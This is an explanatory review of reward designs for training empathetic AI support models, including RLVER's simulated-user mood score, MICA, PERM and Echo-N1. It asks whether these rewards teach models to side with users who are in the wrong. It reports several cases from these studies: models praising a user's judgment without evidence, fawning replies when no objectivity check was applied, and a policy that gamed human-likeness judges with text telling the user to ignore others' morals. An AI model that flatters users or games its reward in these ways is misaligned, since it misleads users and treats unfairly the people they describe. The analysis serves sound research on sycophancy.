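Magill and colleagues pooled 36 studies in a 2018 meta-analysis, mostly of counselling about alcohol and other drugs. Clients of counsellors who used more MI-consistent behaviours expressed more change talk (a correlation of .55), but also more sustain talk (.40). The amount of change talk alone did not significantly predict later behaviour, whereas more sustain talk went with worse outcomes (.19). A higher share of change talk went with less risky behaviour (.16), but the share of change talk was only weakly related to the share of the counsellor's behaviours that were MI-consistent (.11). Counting approved behaviours is therefore a poor way to predict whether a client will change, and the balance of the client's own talk predicts it only slightly better.

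The rule against unrequested advice has better support. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) compared automated counsellors with professional sessions, each of which contained more than 20 instances of change talk. In the professional sessions, change talk tended to come from clients' own reflection, while two of the automated counsellors led with advice and may have held it back. This is a reason to rank Reply D low, but the evidence concerns how people talk about habits such as diet. Nobody in these studies measured whether a client later treated a sister more fairly.

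## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for improving the user's mood?

Unlike counselling codes, which rate what a supporter says, a mood reward is based on the effect on the user, so any kind of reply can score well if the user feels better afterwards. Early systems estimated this effect from text. In 2020, Shin and colleagues, the team behind HappyBot, trained a model to predict the sentiment of the user's next message, and rewarded replies that made the prediction more positive. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023) describes a system that aims to lead the user to a better state over several turns. It uses reinforcement learning to choose which of several expert networks should shape each reply.

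In newer systems, the model being trained talks to a simulated user, whose mood score changes after every reply. The main example is RLVER ("reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards"), which Wang and colleagues developed at Tencent and published at ICLR 2026.

### How SAGE simulates a user

RLVER takes its simulated users from SAGE, the chatbot-testing framework in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Each user has a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention.

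A language model creates each persona from a few character traits and three sentences the person might say to friends, filling in a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking. One example is an outgoing, impatient 28-year-old singing teacher. A second prompt produces the background, covering what happened, who was in conflict and what the person has already tried. The background also lists in advance which kinds of reply will raise the person's mood and which will lower it.

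The goal is to have a heart-to-heart talk. The hidden intention is what the person wants from it, such as to be heard, get useful advice, be guided towards self-reflection or be told they were not at fault. The simulated user may hint at this intention but not state it.

After each reply, the language model works through five steps. It analyses what the supporter meant, whether the reply suits the user's goal and hidden intention, what the user is thinking and how the user feels about the reply. Finally it gives a number from −10 to +10, which changes the mood score:

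e_t = e_{t−1} + change.

The mood score runs from 0 to 100. Another prompt then produces the user's next message in a tone that fits the new mood. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score they break off the conversation.

Suppose SAGE simulated the user who screamed at her sister. The table gives invented mood changes for the four replies under two hidden intentions.

| Reply | She wants to hear that she was not at fault | She wants help to reflect |
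|---|---|---|
| A: sympathises and takes her side | +8 | +1 |
| B: sympathises without taking sides | +4 | +3 |
| C: acknowledges her feelings and criticises the screaming | −5 | +8 |
| D: criticises and tells her to apologise | −9 | −3 |

Her conduct is the same in both columns. Unlike an EPITOME classifier that barely uses the seeker's post, this scorer receives a full account of what she did as part of the background. But it is prompted to judge how she feels about the reply, not whether the reply is fair, so her conduct affects the score only as far as it matters to her, and her sister's mood is not scored.

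### From a mood score to a reward

Wang and colleagues use the user's final mood as the reward for the whole conversation:

r = e_T / 100,

where T is the last turn. Conversations end after at most eight or ten turns (the paper gives both figures). If the user finishes at 85, the reward is 0.85, and it counts for every reply in the conversation.

This arrangement allows some candour, because a criticism that lowers the user's mood halfway through does not reduce the reward if the mood has fully recovered by the end. But recovery takes turns, since each reply can raise the score by at most 10 points. A policy that never upsets the user can therefore reach 100 more easily.

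Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, in conversations with 500 users simulated by the language model DeepSeek-V3. They tried both PPO, with one conversation per user, and GRPO, with four.

The prompt also steered the policy by describing the user as a friend and giving the goal as "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". It didn't mention honesty or the other people in the friend's story, so the instructions and the reward encouraged the same behavior. In half the training runs, the policy also had to write out its reasoning before each reply, and it got no reward if it didn't mark off the reasoning correctly.

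### What the training achieved

The table shows the average final mood of 100 new simulated users on the Sentient Benchmark, SAGE's test of emotional support. The last column gives the average for a separate test of casual chat.

| Model | Final mood | Users who reached 100 | Users who ended below 10 | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
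| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models available, although Gemini had a shorter prompt that also mentioned giving users the help they need. Training did little harm to other abilities. The best version's mathematics test score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, and its coding test score rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

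The test users were new, but as in training, DeepSeek-V3 simulated them and the same prompts generated their mood scores. The rise in final mood therefore measures how well the policy learned to raise this simulator's mood scores, much as PARTNER's empathy gain measured success with its own classifier. In casual chat, where users had different aims, the gain was about a third as large, and the best version still scored 21 points below Gemini.

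Reasoning raised scores by 17.5 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO, though the versions with and without reasoning used different prompts, which may explain some of the gain. The ranking of PPO and GRPO is less certain. When Wang and colleagues followed 30 test users through training, the reasoning version scored higher with GRPO (83.8) than with PPO (79.7).

### Why did a harder user train worse models?

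Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding simulated user, which had to keep the hidden intention secret and responded well only to replies that addressed it explicitly. Given the same set of replies, the ordinary user's mood rose after 52.4% of them and the demanding user's after 33.1%. Training with the demanding user produced a less perceptive model than training with the ordinary one. All the models in this table used PPO.

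| Training user | Reasoning | Final mood, ordinary test users | Final mood, harder test users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harder | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Harder | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Models trained with the ordinary user did better than those trained with the harder user, even when tested with the harder one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict, reserved user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. This is plausible, because a weak model rarely happens to produce a reply that satisfies such a user.

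According to Wang and colleagues, the ordinary user may respond positively to general encouragement or support even when it misses the hidden intention. A policy can therefore gain reward by encouraging everyone, including a user who wanted help to see her own part in a quarrel. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from this, because the harder user was both less talkative and less easily pleased. Testing a user who spoke openly but ignored general encouragement would separate the effects of these two differences.

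### From solving problems to praise and empathy

To see how the replies changed, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in each one. They sorted the strategies into five groups.

| Group | Strategies it contains |
|---|---|
| Praise | Praising the user's qualities, positive thoughts or actions |
| Deep empathy | Restating the problem with empathy, understanding a hidden intention, telling a story of one's own, or self-disclosure that agrees with the user's view |
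| Emotional venting | Offering to listen, or helping the user let out negative feelings |
| Advice | Advice specific to the user's situation |
| Problem analysis | Analysis of the user's issue |

Praise and deep empathy became much more frequent. For the PPO version with reasoning, deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53. Wang and colleagues describe the measure as the share of turns that contain a strategy, but a share can't exceed 1, so these figures are probably counts per conversation. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every run, and problem analysis also remained rare.

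The strategies also became more effective, at least with the simulated users. Wang and colleagues averaged the change in the user's mood after each use of a strategy. At the start, nearly all the strategies lowered it, including the empathetic ones. By the end, deep empathy raised it by about 4 points per use in the PPO version with reasoning, and the average for advice had risen from −4 to slightly above zero. The policy had evidently learned something about wording and timing, as well as to advise less.

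Endorsement could be part of this change. "You were right to stand up to her" praises an action, and "I would have shouted too" is self-disclosure that agrees with the user. The detailed instructions for labelling strategies include "If it were me, I would probably explode on the spot!" as an example of such self-disclosure and "This would make anyone explode!" as an example of helping someone vent. Either sentence would excuse the screaming if said to the user who screamed at her sister.

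But the same groups also contain strategies in which the supporter takes nobody's side. A supporter can restate a problem with empathy just to acknowledge it, or praise a user for deciding to apologise. Wang and colleagues report frequencies only for whole groups, so the rise in deep empathy could consist entirely of restated problems and well-understood needs. Candour is just as hard to identify from these figures, because the labelling instructions put criticism, such as telling a struggling student that their attitude and method are at fault, under problem analysis, which also covers analysis that blames no one.

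A language model also rated each version on a scale from −5, for replies that put solutions first, to +5, for replies that put empathy first. The original model started well below zero, and the two reasoning versions finished at about +4. The rating prompt describes the empathetic end as prioritising "emotional validation", so a high score indicates that a model validates feelings a lot, but not whether it also validates actions.

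*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result somewhat differently. It labelled RLVER's replies with the ten tactics that Zhan and colleagues used for MINT, and found that RLVER relied particularly on advice, validation and assistance. Both findings may be right, because the two lists define advice differently and the conversations also differed. Still, they suggest that "from solving problems to empathy" is too simple a summary.

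In one of the conversations that Wang and colleagues printed, a user wanted praise after proposing an idea at work. Their boss had cut them off and said that the idea lacked depth. The trained model told the user that they had shown courage, stayed true to their professional judgment and displayed "leadership, whether people recognize it or not". It offered to help them present the idea again with better framing, but it never asked what the idea was.

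The model praised the user's judgment without any information about it, and the boss may have been right. The user had a hidden intention of receiving sincere praise and support, so the reward gave the model no reason to find out whether the boss was right. The comfort may still be welcome, and speaking up in front of a hostile room can take courage even if the idea is bad. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the model's strengths, and a single conversation can't show how often it praises people without evidence.

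### In what sense is the reward verifiable?

In mathematics training, a "verifiable" reward usually comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a known correct one. RLVER has no such answer, but Wang and colleagues call its scores verifiable because each one follows from a fixed series of reasoning steps, based on the persona, the background and the conversation so far. They also describe the scores as deterministic.

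An advantage of this procedure over a classifier is that a developer can read the simulated user's thoughts to find out why a reply lowered the score by, say, 6 points. An EPITOME classifier gives only a label and the words that support it. The developer can check that the simulated user's explanation fits the script, but not whether a real person in that situation would feel the same, because there is no such person to ask.

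Zhang, Ma and colleagues found a correlation of .82 between the mood score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire. Clients normally fill it in to rate how a helper treats them, but here DeepSeek-V3 did so, using the inner thoughts of simulated users that it also played by default. The correlation shows that a simulated user's thoughts and mood are consistent with each other, but not whether either resembles what people think and feel.

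The questionnaire even covers genuineness, but a simulated user who has just enjoyed being praised cannot easily tell whether the praise was sincere.

Wang and colleagues also argue that their reward resists hacking, and they have several reasons:

- The score comes with readable reasoning, while a learned reward model hides its faults in its weights.
- The 500 users want different things, so no single formula should please them all.
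- The model didn't succeed simply by writing more. At first, the PPO version with reasoning wrote shorter replies than the direct version, and its replies grew longer only after its scores had risen.
- Advice remained rare, which they take as a sign that the reward doesn't encourage low-effort shortcuts.

The strongest of these arguments is that users vary, so a policy that told everyone they were blameless would score worse with users who wanted criticism or self-reflection. But ordinary users like general encouragement, so a policy that offers it can do tolerably well with almost anyone. The direct versions' drift towards generic reassurance, described earlier, may be an example. The figures on length rule out only one shortcut, and whether rare advice is a good sign depends on how many users needed advice.

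If a user wants to hear that she did nothing wrong, and the policy infers this and tells her so warmly and specifically, none of these checks would flag the reply. The reward has worked as its designers intended, and the problem is that it treats her mood as the measure of a good reply.

### Users who manipulate or demand validation

Simulated users may also be easier to help than real ones. According to *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), simulated users often explain themselves clearly, respond constructively and accept support within a few turns, which can make evaluations too optimistic.

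In *Can You Break RLVER?*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested RLVER on less cooperative users. Their Adversarial Empathy Benchmark has six types of difficult conversation, in which users manipulate the model, escalate the conflict or press for unconditional validation. The scoring penalises formulaic replies. They ran 480 conversations with two RLVER models and two untrained Qwen models, each with and without reasoning.

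The PPO version with reasoning averaged a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often. So the training carried over to users who behave badly towards the model.

A user who demands agreement will feel better after getting it, so a high final score could mean that the model calmly resisted the pressure and kept the user's trust, or that it gave in. Penalising formulaic replies doesn't stop the model from giving in, because it can do so with a thoughtful reply tailored to the user. None of the headline results measure how often the model accepted an unfair claim.

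The untrained model's score is also surprisingly high. It scored the equivalent of 76 out of 100 with manipulative users, while the original Qwen model, which is the same size, scored only 13.3 with the supposedly cooperative users of the Sentient Benchmark. Either the difficult users were easier to please or the two final scores aren't comparable. In both cases, a high score is hard to interpret without knowing how the simulated user was built.

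S K and colleagues developed the Emotional Consistency Score to measure how well a model tracks the user's emotional state, separately from how much it improves that state. The PPO version with reasoning was better than the untrained model at improving the user's mood, but it did not score significantly higher on tracking it (p = 0.65). The researchers note that the score covers only tracking that shows in the model's behaviour, and they limit the finding to this family of simulators.

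*EIBench* (2026) addresses user pressure more directly. It contains 2,222 role-plays with a simulated user, most of them for training. One of its four scene types requires the model to "remain firm but warm" when the user pushes against a boundary. Each scene has its own target, defined by the user's emotion and the relationship between the user and the model. The target is a plausible good outcome and need not be a perfect mood.

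Such a target could suit a user who insists that her sister deserved to be screamed at. A good conversation might leave her a little annoyed but still willing to talk, and training toward that outcome would not have to reward the policy for raising her mood score to 100. Someone still has to decide on the right outcome, and people may disagree about what that is in a family quarrel.

### Rewarding each reply

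RLVER's single reward for a whole conversation gives a clumsy reply the same credit as the excellent one that followed it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MAPO*, give every reply its own reward. They replace the mood score with three needs for empathy: cognitive (being understood), affective (being comforted) and proactive (being encouraged or moved to act). Each need is a number, and 0 means that it has been met. The user's overall distance from having all three met is

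φ = √(x² + y² + z²).

After each reply, a language-model judge estimates how much each need has changed, with each change limited to less than 2 points in either direction. The reward is the resulting fall in φ, so lowering a greater need by the same amount gives a larger reward. Suppose the cognitive need is 3, the affective need is 4 and the third need is 0, so that φ is 5. A reply that lowers the affective need to 3 reduces φ to 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A reply that lowers the cognitive need to 2 receives a reward of 0.53.

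Zhang, Sun and colleagues use the fall in φ rather than φ itself, because φ depends mostly on earlier turns. Even a poor reply late in a good conversation would leave the user close to 0.

Some replies pay off later, so MAPO also calculates a return for each turn, which adds discounted future rewards to the immediate one:

R_t = r_t + 0.95 r_{t+1} + 0.95² r_{t+2} + …

The training method compares each return with the returns at the same turn in other conversations, and each immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all replies in the batch. The update gives the two comparisons equal weight.

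If the policy tells the user that screaming was unfair, the remark might earn −0.3 but lead to a frank conversation in which the next two replies earn 0.6 and 0.5. With later rewards discounted, the remark's return is −0.3 + 0.57 + 0.45 = 0.72, so the half of the training signal based on the return may favour the remark while the other half counts against it. Under RLVER's reward, the temporary dip would not matter by itself. Crediting each reply separately makes learning more precise, but it can also increase the penalty for telling a painful truth.

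The judge's standard matters even more. In a revised version of the paper, which renames the method MICA, the researchers describe a reply as misaligned if it analyses the situation when the user needs emotional validation. That is often a fair criticism. But when a user is at fault and wants only validation, a judge applying this standard would mark down the reply that helps her think.

The table gives the revised version's results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model Wang and colleagues used. EMPA is the simulated environment that supplied the training reward, and the other two are separate tests of emotional intelligence.

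| Method | EMPA | EmoBench | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 51.5 | 54.5 |
| GRPO, one reward per conversation | 28.2 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| MICA | 58.2 | 54.2 | 55.8 |

Rewarding individual replies clearly worked better than GRPO in the training environment, EMPA. The gain there was 42.5 points, compared with 2.7 and 1.3 points on two separate tests. Those tests use single questions instead of conversations, so they may miss some of what the model learned, but most of the improvement appeared in the environment that supplied the reward.

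The new reward also produced a different style. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* found that MICA mostly paraphrased what users said, whatever emotion they expressed, while RLVER used a wider range of tactics. Two rewards for making a simulated user feel better can thus produce quite different habits. Paraphrasing is less likely than praise to endorse a user outright, though repeating a one-sided account can still leave the blame it assigns unchallenged.

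Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained with three different language models as the judge to check whether the results depended on that choice. The average EMPA score for the 7-billion-parameter model varied by only 2.7 points. The judges gave rewards of different sizes but largely agreed on which needs a reply had met. This makes it unlikely that the policy was exploiting the quirks of one judge, but the test would not detect a bias that all three judges share, such as a bias toward validation.

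## Do language-model judges and learned reward models correct the faults of classifiers?

Many of the empathy rewards published since 2025 come from general language models used as judges, or from reward models trained on comparisons between replies. A judge can read the whole conversation, follow written criteria and explain its score. EPITOME's classifiers hardly use the message a reply is answering, and a designer can't make them assess anything beyond the labels they learned. A judge's score can therefore take more account of context, though the judge may still use the context badly or have no instruction to consider what the user did.

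### Learning from good and bad replies

In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for a system that answers long Chinese posts about personal problems. They collected 40,959 posts and 168,470 replies from counselling sites and forums. For each post, the good example is a counsellor's reply, and the bad examples are replies with the wrong emotion, generic sentences that recur across the collection, and replies to other posts.

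The reward model converts the post q and a reply a into lists of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. Training minimises

max(0, sim(q, bad reply) − sim(q, good reply) + m),

where m is the gap the model should leave between good and bad. If m is 0.2 and the similarities are 0.7 for the good reply and 0.6 for the bad one, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the two further apart.

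During reinforcement learning, a reply earns 1 point if its similarity to the post exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns another point for following a set format, in which it reasons about the user's emotions, their causes, what the user wants and how to respond before it answers. Once a reply passes the threshold, adding sympathy doesn't increase the reward, whereas PARTNER's reward rose until the empathy score reached its maximum.

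This method targets two faults of classifiers. Its bad examples include generic sentences, so "I'm sorry to hear that" should score badly. They also include replies to other posts, so the score has to depend on the post. But none of the bad examples is a reply that wrongly takes the user's side. Reply A, which blames the sister's lateness, and Reply C, which also mentions the screaming, are both plainly about this quarrel, so both could pass the threshold.

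Twenty members of the public ranked answers from six systems and put Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time on the new collection, compared with 16.3% for its base model. On an older collection, its lead over the nearest rival, DeepSeek-R1, was narrower (37.5% to 28.0%). Yao and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately only with automatic text measures, so the rankings don't measure how much the reward contributed.

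A reward model can also learn from ratings by the people who received the replies. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) uses 672 conversations in which participants rated the empathy they perceived, and trains a model to predict the rating from the whole conversation. Training penalises squared error, as well as any failure to rank a more empathetic rewrite above the original or the original above an unempathetic rewrite. Participants wanted much more empathy when discussing a distressing situation than when learning a skill, so the researchers set different targets for different tasks.

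Using participants' ratings addresses EPITOME's reliance on outside annotators, but it doesn't give the sister any more say. Perceived empathy correlated at .64 with satisfaction, and the user who screamed may be most satisfied with a reply that excuses her.

### Understanding, expression and reception

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on Barrett-Lennard's three phases of empathy. The policy writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply, and a language-model judge scores them from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Resonation is how accurately the analysis captures the user's feelings, their causes and the needs behind them. Expression is how naturally the reply conveys that understanding. Reception is how the reply would feel to the user, which the judge estimates by taking the user's perspective.

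After rescaling each mark to between 0 and 1, the researchers combine the three with a harmonic mean:

empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception).

The table uses invented marks, which this example divides by 5.

| Reply | Resonation | Expression | Reception | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, but the user hates it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
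| Reply A: takes her side | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reply C: names the screaming | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

One low mark sharply lowers the harmonic mean, so a policy can't make up for a poor understanding of the user with warm phrases. The harmonic mean also heavily penalizes replies that displease the user. Reply C scores 0.13 below Reply A on an ordinary average and 0.20 below it on the harmonic mean. However, C could get the higher mark for reception if the judge inferred that this user wanted help to reflect.

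A fourth mark, from a "bystander", covers usefulness, clarity, concision, objectivity and accuracy, each worth 20 points out of 100. The full reward is

r = empathy + 0.5 × (bystander − 1),

where the bystander's mark also runs from 0 to 1. A perfect mark costs nothing, and the worst possible mark costs 0.5.

PERM's criteria address several faults of EPITOME's labels. An analysis that contradicts the user's account gets the lowest mark for resonation, so PARTNER's misreading of the seeker who felt paranoid would lose points if it appeared in the analysis. Replies that rely on fillers such as "I can understand why" get only 2 for expression. But the resonation marks apply to the analysis, not to the reply that the user reads. A policy could score well by recognising in the analysis that the user is ashamed of screaming, and then tell her in the reply that she has nothing to be ashamed of.

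Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 messages and tested it on EQ-Bench3, a benchmark in which a language model grades responses to difficult social situations. "Practical judgment" in the table is the benchmark's score for balancing emotional understanding with useful guidance.

| Version | Overall (0–100) | Warmth (0–20) | Practical judgment (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
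| Before training | 60.1 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| PERM | 66.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| Without resonation | 62.3 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| Without expression | 66.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Without reception | 65.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Without the bystander | 64.9 | 13.1 | 12.5 |

Understanding mattered most, and expression, which is closest to what EPITOME's classifiers measure, mattered least. A model trained with PARTNER's reward scored 59.7, slightly below the untrained model. Without the bystander, the model became warmer and less practical, and Wang and colleagues report that it produced "ingratiating or fawning responses" when the bystander's influence was weak or absent. A judge that scores only empathy can therefore push a model towards flattery, even with a detailed rubric.

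In a study with 68 people, participants preferred PERM's replies to the original model's for empathy on everyday messages, by 62.5% to 37.5%. On the same messages, they were evenly split between PERM and a model trained with a general-purpose reward model, but they favoured PERM on the harder EQ-Bench3 situations.

One of these situations involves a teenager who picks fights to avoid chores. The original model, speaking as the parent, asked him to respect the rules. The PERM version sympathised first and still insisted that he do the dishes: "I need you to do your part around here." After this training, a model can evidently sympathise and still make a firm demand. But the person at fault in this example was the teenager, not the user whose reaction the judge was imagining.

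### Adding up marks

The judge in Yuan and colleagues' Kardia-R1 combines marks for five qualities into a score that makes up a third of the reward. If the five marks count equally, empathy contributes at most a fifteenth of the total, and high marks for fluency and safety can offset a low mark for empathy more than PERM's harmonic mean would allow.

In Yuan and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning added little to what the models had learned by imitation. It raised the average empathy score by 0.02 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model.

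A general-purpose reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family supplied the alternative reward that had left three of the four models well behind Kardia-R1. Wang and colleagues compared PERM with a reward model from the same family, and training with that one improved on the untrained model. The results may differ because Kardia-R1's outputs include labelled sections of reasoning, which are probably rare in a general reward model's training data. In any case, a reward model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it will work for empathy.

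### Criteria written for each user

A fixed rubric treats all users alike, although some want comfort and others want a plan. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends PERM with a judge that writes criteria for each user, then marks the reply against them. The judge receives memories from the user's earlier chats, a description of their personality and the current situation. Because the criteria vary between attempts, the researchers can average the marks from eight attempts. They kept PERM's harmonic mean and its bystander penalty, which discourages padded replies.

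This work has the best evidence that the context given to a judge can affect the policy trained on its scores. A model trained with the full judge averaged 4.34 out of 5 on users with unfamiliar personalities. When the judge lacked the memories, the personality description or the situation during training, the average fell to between 4.02 and 4.07.

A model that knows the user better may also endorse the user's view more persuasively. One user complained that "they basically said my restaurant experience doesn't count". The trained model answered that it was "completely valid to feel frustrated", called the skills highly transferable and connected them with data analysis. Zheng and colleagues praise the reply for recognising how much this person values their achievements. But the reply treats the experience as unfairly dismissed, when an employer might only have said that the job required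 something else.

### Rewarding the judge's reasoning

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a judge of their own for a companion chatbot. It writes a short profile of the user, infers their preferences, marks two candidate replies and picks the better one. The judge itself learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = quality of the reasoning × correctness of the verdict.

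The first term scores the judge's reasoning from 0 to 1, and the second is 1 if the judge picks the right reply and 0 if it doesn't. Because the two are multiplied, a judge that picks the right reply with reasoning worth 0.5 gets 0.5, but it gets nothing for a plausible explanation of a wrong answer.

The researchers also tried rewarding the judge for its verdict alone. The reward soon plateaued, and accuracy on held-out examples then fell, which suggests that the judge was overfitting. They found that it relied on stylistic features and gave fragile arguments. When the reward included both terms, the judge's accuracy kept improving.

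The finished judge compares each of the chatbot's replies with a middling reference reply written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chatbot gets an empathy reward of 1 if the judge prefers its reply and 0 if not. The next table shows how often several judges picked the reply that the data marked as better. The familiar test used dialogues and preferences from the annotators who had supplied the training data. In the new test, a different language model, Kimi-K2, wrote the candidate replies.

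| Judge | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Echo-N1's judge, 32 billion parameters | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Echo-N1's judge, 8 billion parameters | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B without this training | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a long prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| WorldPM, a reward model that outputs only a number | 98.0% | 78.3% |

The first four judges had to choose the correct reply in both presentation orders, so random guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so guessing would succeed half the time. Its figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the others.

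The fall from 93.3% to 69.0% matters because reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes. As training proceeds, the policy's replies become less like the ones the judge learned from, so the judge's accuracy during training is probably closer to its accuracy on new data.

Even that accuracy doesn't guarantee a good reward. WorldPM scored higher than Echo-N1's judge on both tests in the table, but when Zhang and colleagues used it as a reward, the policy's replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The preferred replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer, and it had learned to favour length. Comparing replies with a reference delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replies from the policy trained with Echo-N1's judge didn't grow in this way.

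A prompted judge can fail in stranger ways. Zhang and colleagues also wanted their chatbot to sound human, and first used leading language models to judge whether it did. The models were right only 42% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. A policy trained against such judges learned to write odd texts that the judges rated as human. One text calls the user a hero, dismisses secular morality as "merely the rules of those who don't understand you" and ends by repeating "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 95% confidence that a human had written it, and attributed the repetition to overflowing emotion. This is only one text, and the judge was grading human-likeness rather than empathy, but the policy raised its score by telling the user to disregard other people's moral standards.

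### Do judges agree with people?

In the main study comparing language models, crowdworkers and experts, Kumar and colleagues (whose expert labels for EPITOME came up earlier) had all three groups rate 200 supportive conversations under four rubrics. The models came close to the experts' level of agreement and were more reliable than the crowdworkers. This helps designers who want cheap labels of expert quality, but approaching the experts' level is a modest achievement because the experts often disagreed with one another about interpretations, and with seekers about how empathetic a reply was.

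Personalised empathy is harder still to verify. Zheng and colleagues asked three trained annotators to score 30 replies using the same information and criteria as their model judges. The rank correlation with the human scores was .38 for Qwen3, the judge used in training, and .49 for DeepSeek. The annotators' correlation with one another was only .12. The researchers call the judges' agreement with people reasonable, but 30 replies leave wide margins of error, and the annotators hardly shared a standard for the judges to match.

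Qwen3 also gave higher scores than DeepSeek. On users held out at random, the untrained model's replies averaged 3.73 with Qwen3 and 2.86 with DeepSeek. After training, both averages rose substantially, to 4.53 and 3.58. The gain is therefore unlikely to come only from a quirk of Qwen3, though both judges could be biased toward replies that validate the user.

Human evaluations can also depend on language models. Experts compared Kardia-R1 with its rivals, and a language model made the final decision when they couldn't settle a disagreement by discussion.

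### Does any rubric consider what the user did?

None of these rewards has a criterion for whether the reply suits the user's conduct or is fair to people outside the conversation. The table lists the closest wording in each.

| Reward | Closest criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, Empathy-R1 | None, since there is no written rubric | Similarity between post and reply |
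| Wang and colleagues, PERM | Avoiding "excessive subjectivity or value judgments" | The reply's tone and neutrality |
| Zhang and colleagues, Echo-N1 | Supporting users "rather than pushing the user toward self-improvement" | Respect for the user's feelings |
| Yuan and colleagues, Kardia-R1 | No "ethical violations" | Harmful content in the reply |
| Zheng and colleagues, personalised empathy | Meeting needs such as "validation, autonomy, practical advice" | What this user wants |

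PERM's objectivity criterion could penalize Reply A for saying that the user had every right to be angry, but it could also penalize Reply C for calling the screaming unfair. The criterion is one of five bystander criteria and can change the reward by at most 0.1, which is less than the difference in reception between the two replies in the example above.

Echo-N1's rubric is one-sided about responsibility. If the user is upset with the chatbot, the chatbot must face the criticism sincerely and try to repair the relationship. The rubric has no corresponding expectation for when the user has hurt somebody else. It gives priority to acknowledging users' views and efforts when others have denied or ignored them. That would be kind to someone whose work had gone unnoticed, but it could also apply to a user who thinks her sister's complaints are unreasonable, since she too feels that someone is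 denying her point of view.

The personalised judge has the most room to consider conduct, because it writes its own criteria. If a user had told the chatbot that she wanted to stop shouting at her family, the criteria might include whether the reply helps her stop. For another user, they might include whether the reply reassures her that she was right. Zheng and colleagues included queries about conflicts and described some as needing empathy that balances several perspectives, but they didn't make that balance a marking criterion.

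Adding the missing criterion would be technically simple, since Zhang, Xie and colleagues' automated judges could already detect endorsement fairly well. Suppose PERM's harmonic mean included a fourth mark, for fairness, on which Reply A scored 0.2 and Reply C scored 1.0. With the other marks unchanged, A's total would fall from 0.80 to 0.46 and C's would rise from 0.60 to 0.67, so training would favor C.

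That mark is hard to give correctly. The judge has only the user's account of the sister, and people who read the same account can disagree about who was at fault. A judge that finds fault too readily would train the policy to lecture users who did nothing wrong. If the user complains about the lateness but leaves out the screaming, even a careful judge has no reason to mark Reply A down.

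## Does training on empathy rewards make a model side with users who are in the wrong?

Training on a reward that ignores fault might not make a model less candid. To find out, researchers have to train a model on the reward and check how it replies to people who were in the wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the mood reward from RLVER. Researchers have also trained models to raise EPITOME-type scores, but nobody appears to have measured how often those models endorse users who are at fault.

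### Changing what the simulated users want

By default, 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied only this share and kept the reward the same. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B three times each at 0%, 24.6% and 50%, and once at 12%. They did not show the policy what a user wanted.

The test posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, had collected them for a benchmark of flattery in language models. Zhang and colleagues used 500 posts by people the readers had blamed and 500 by people they had cleared. The models replied to each post both on its own and with a request added at the end. Some requests were for reassurance and others were for honesty, such as "Please be honest with me: if I'm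 in the wrong here, tell me directly".

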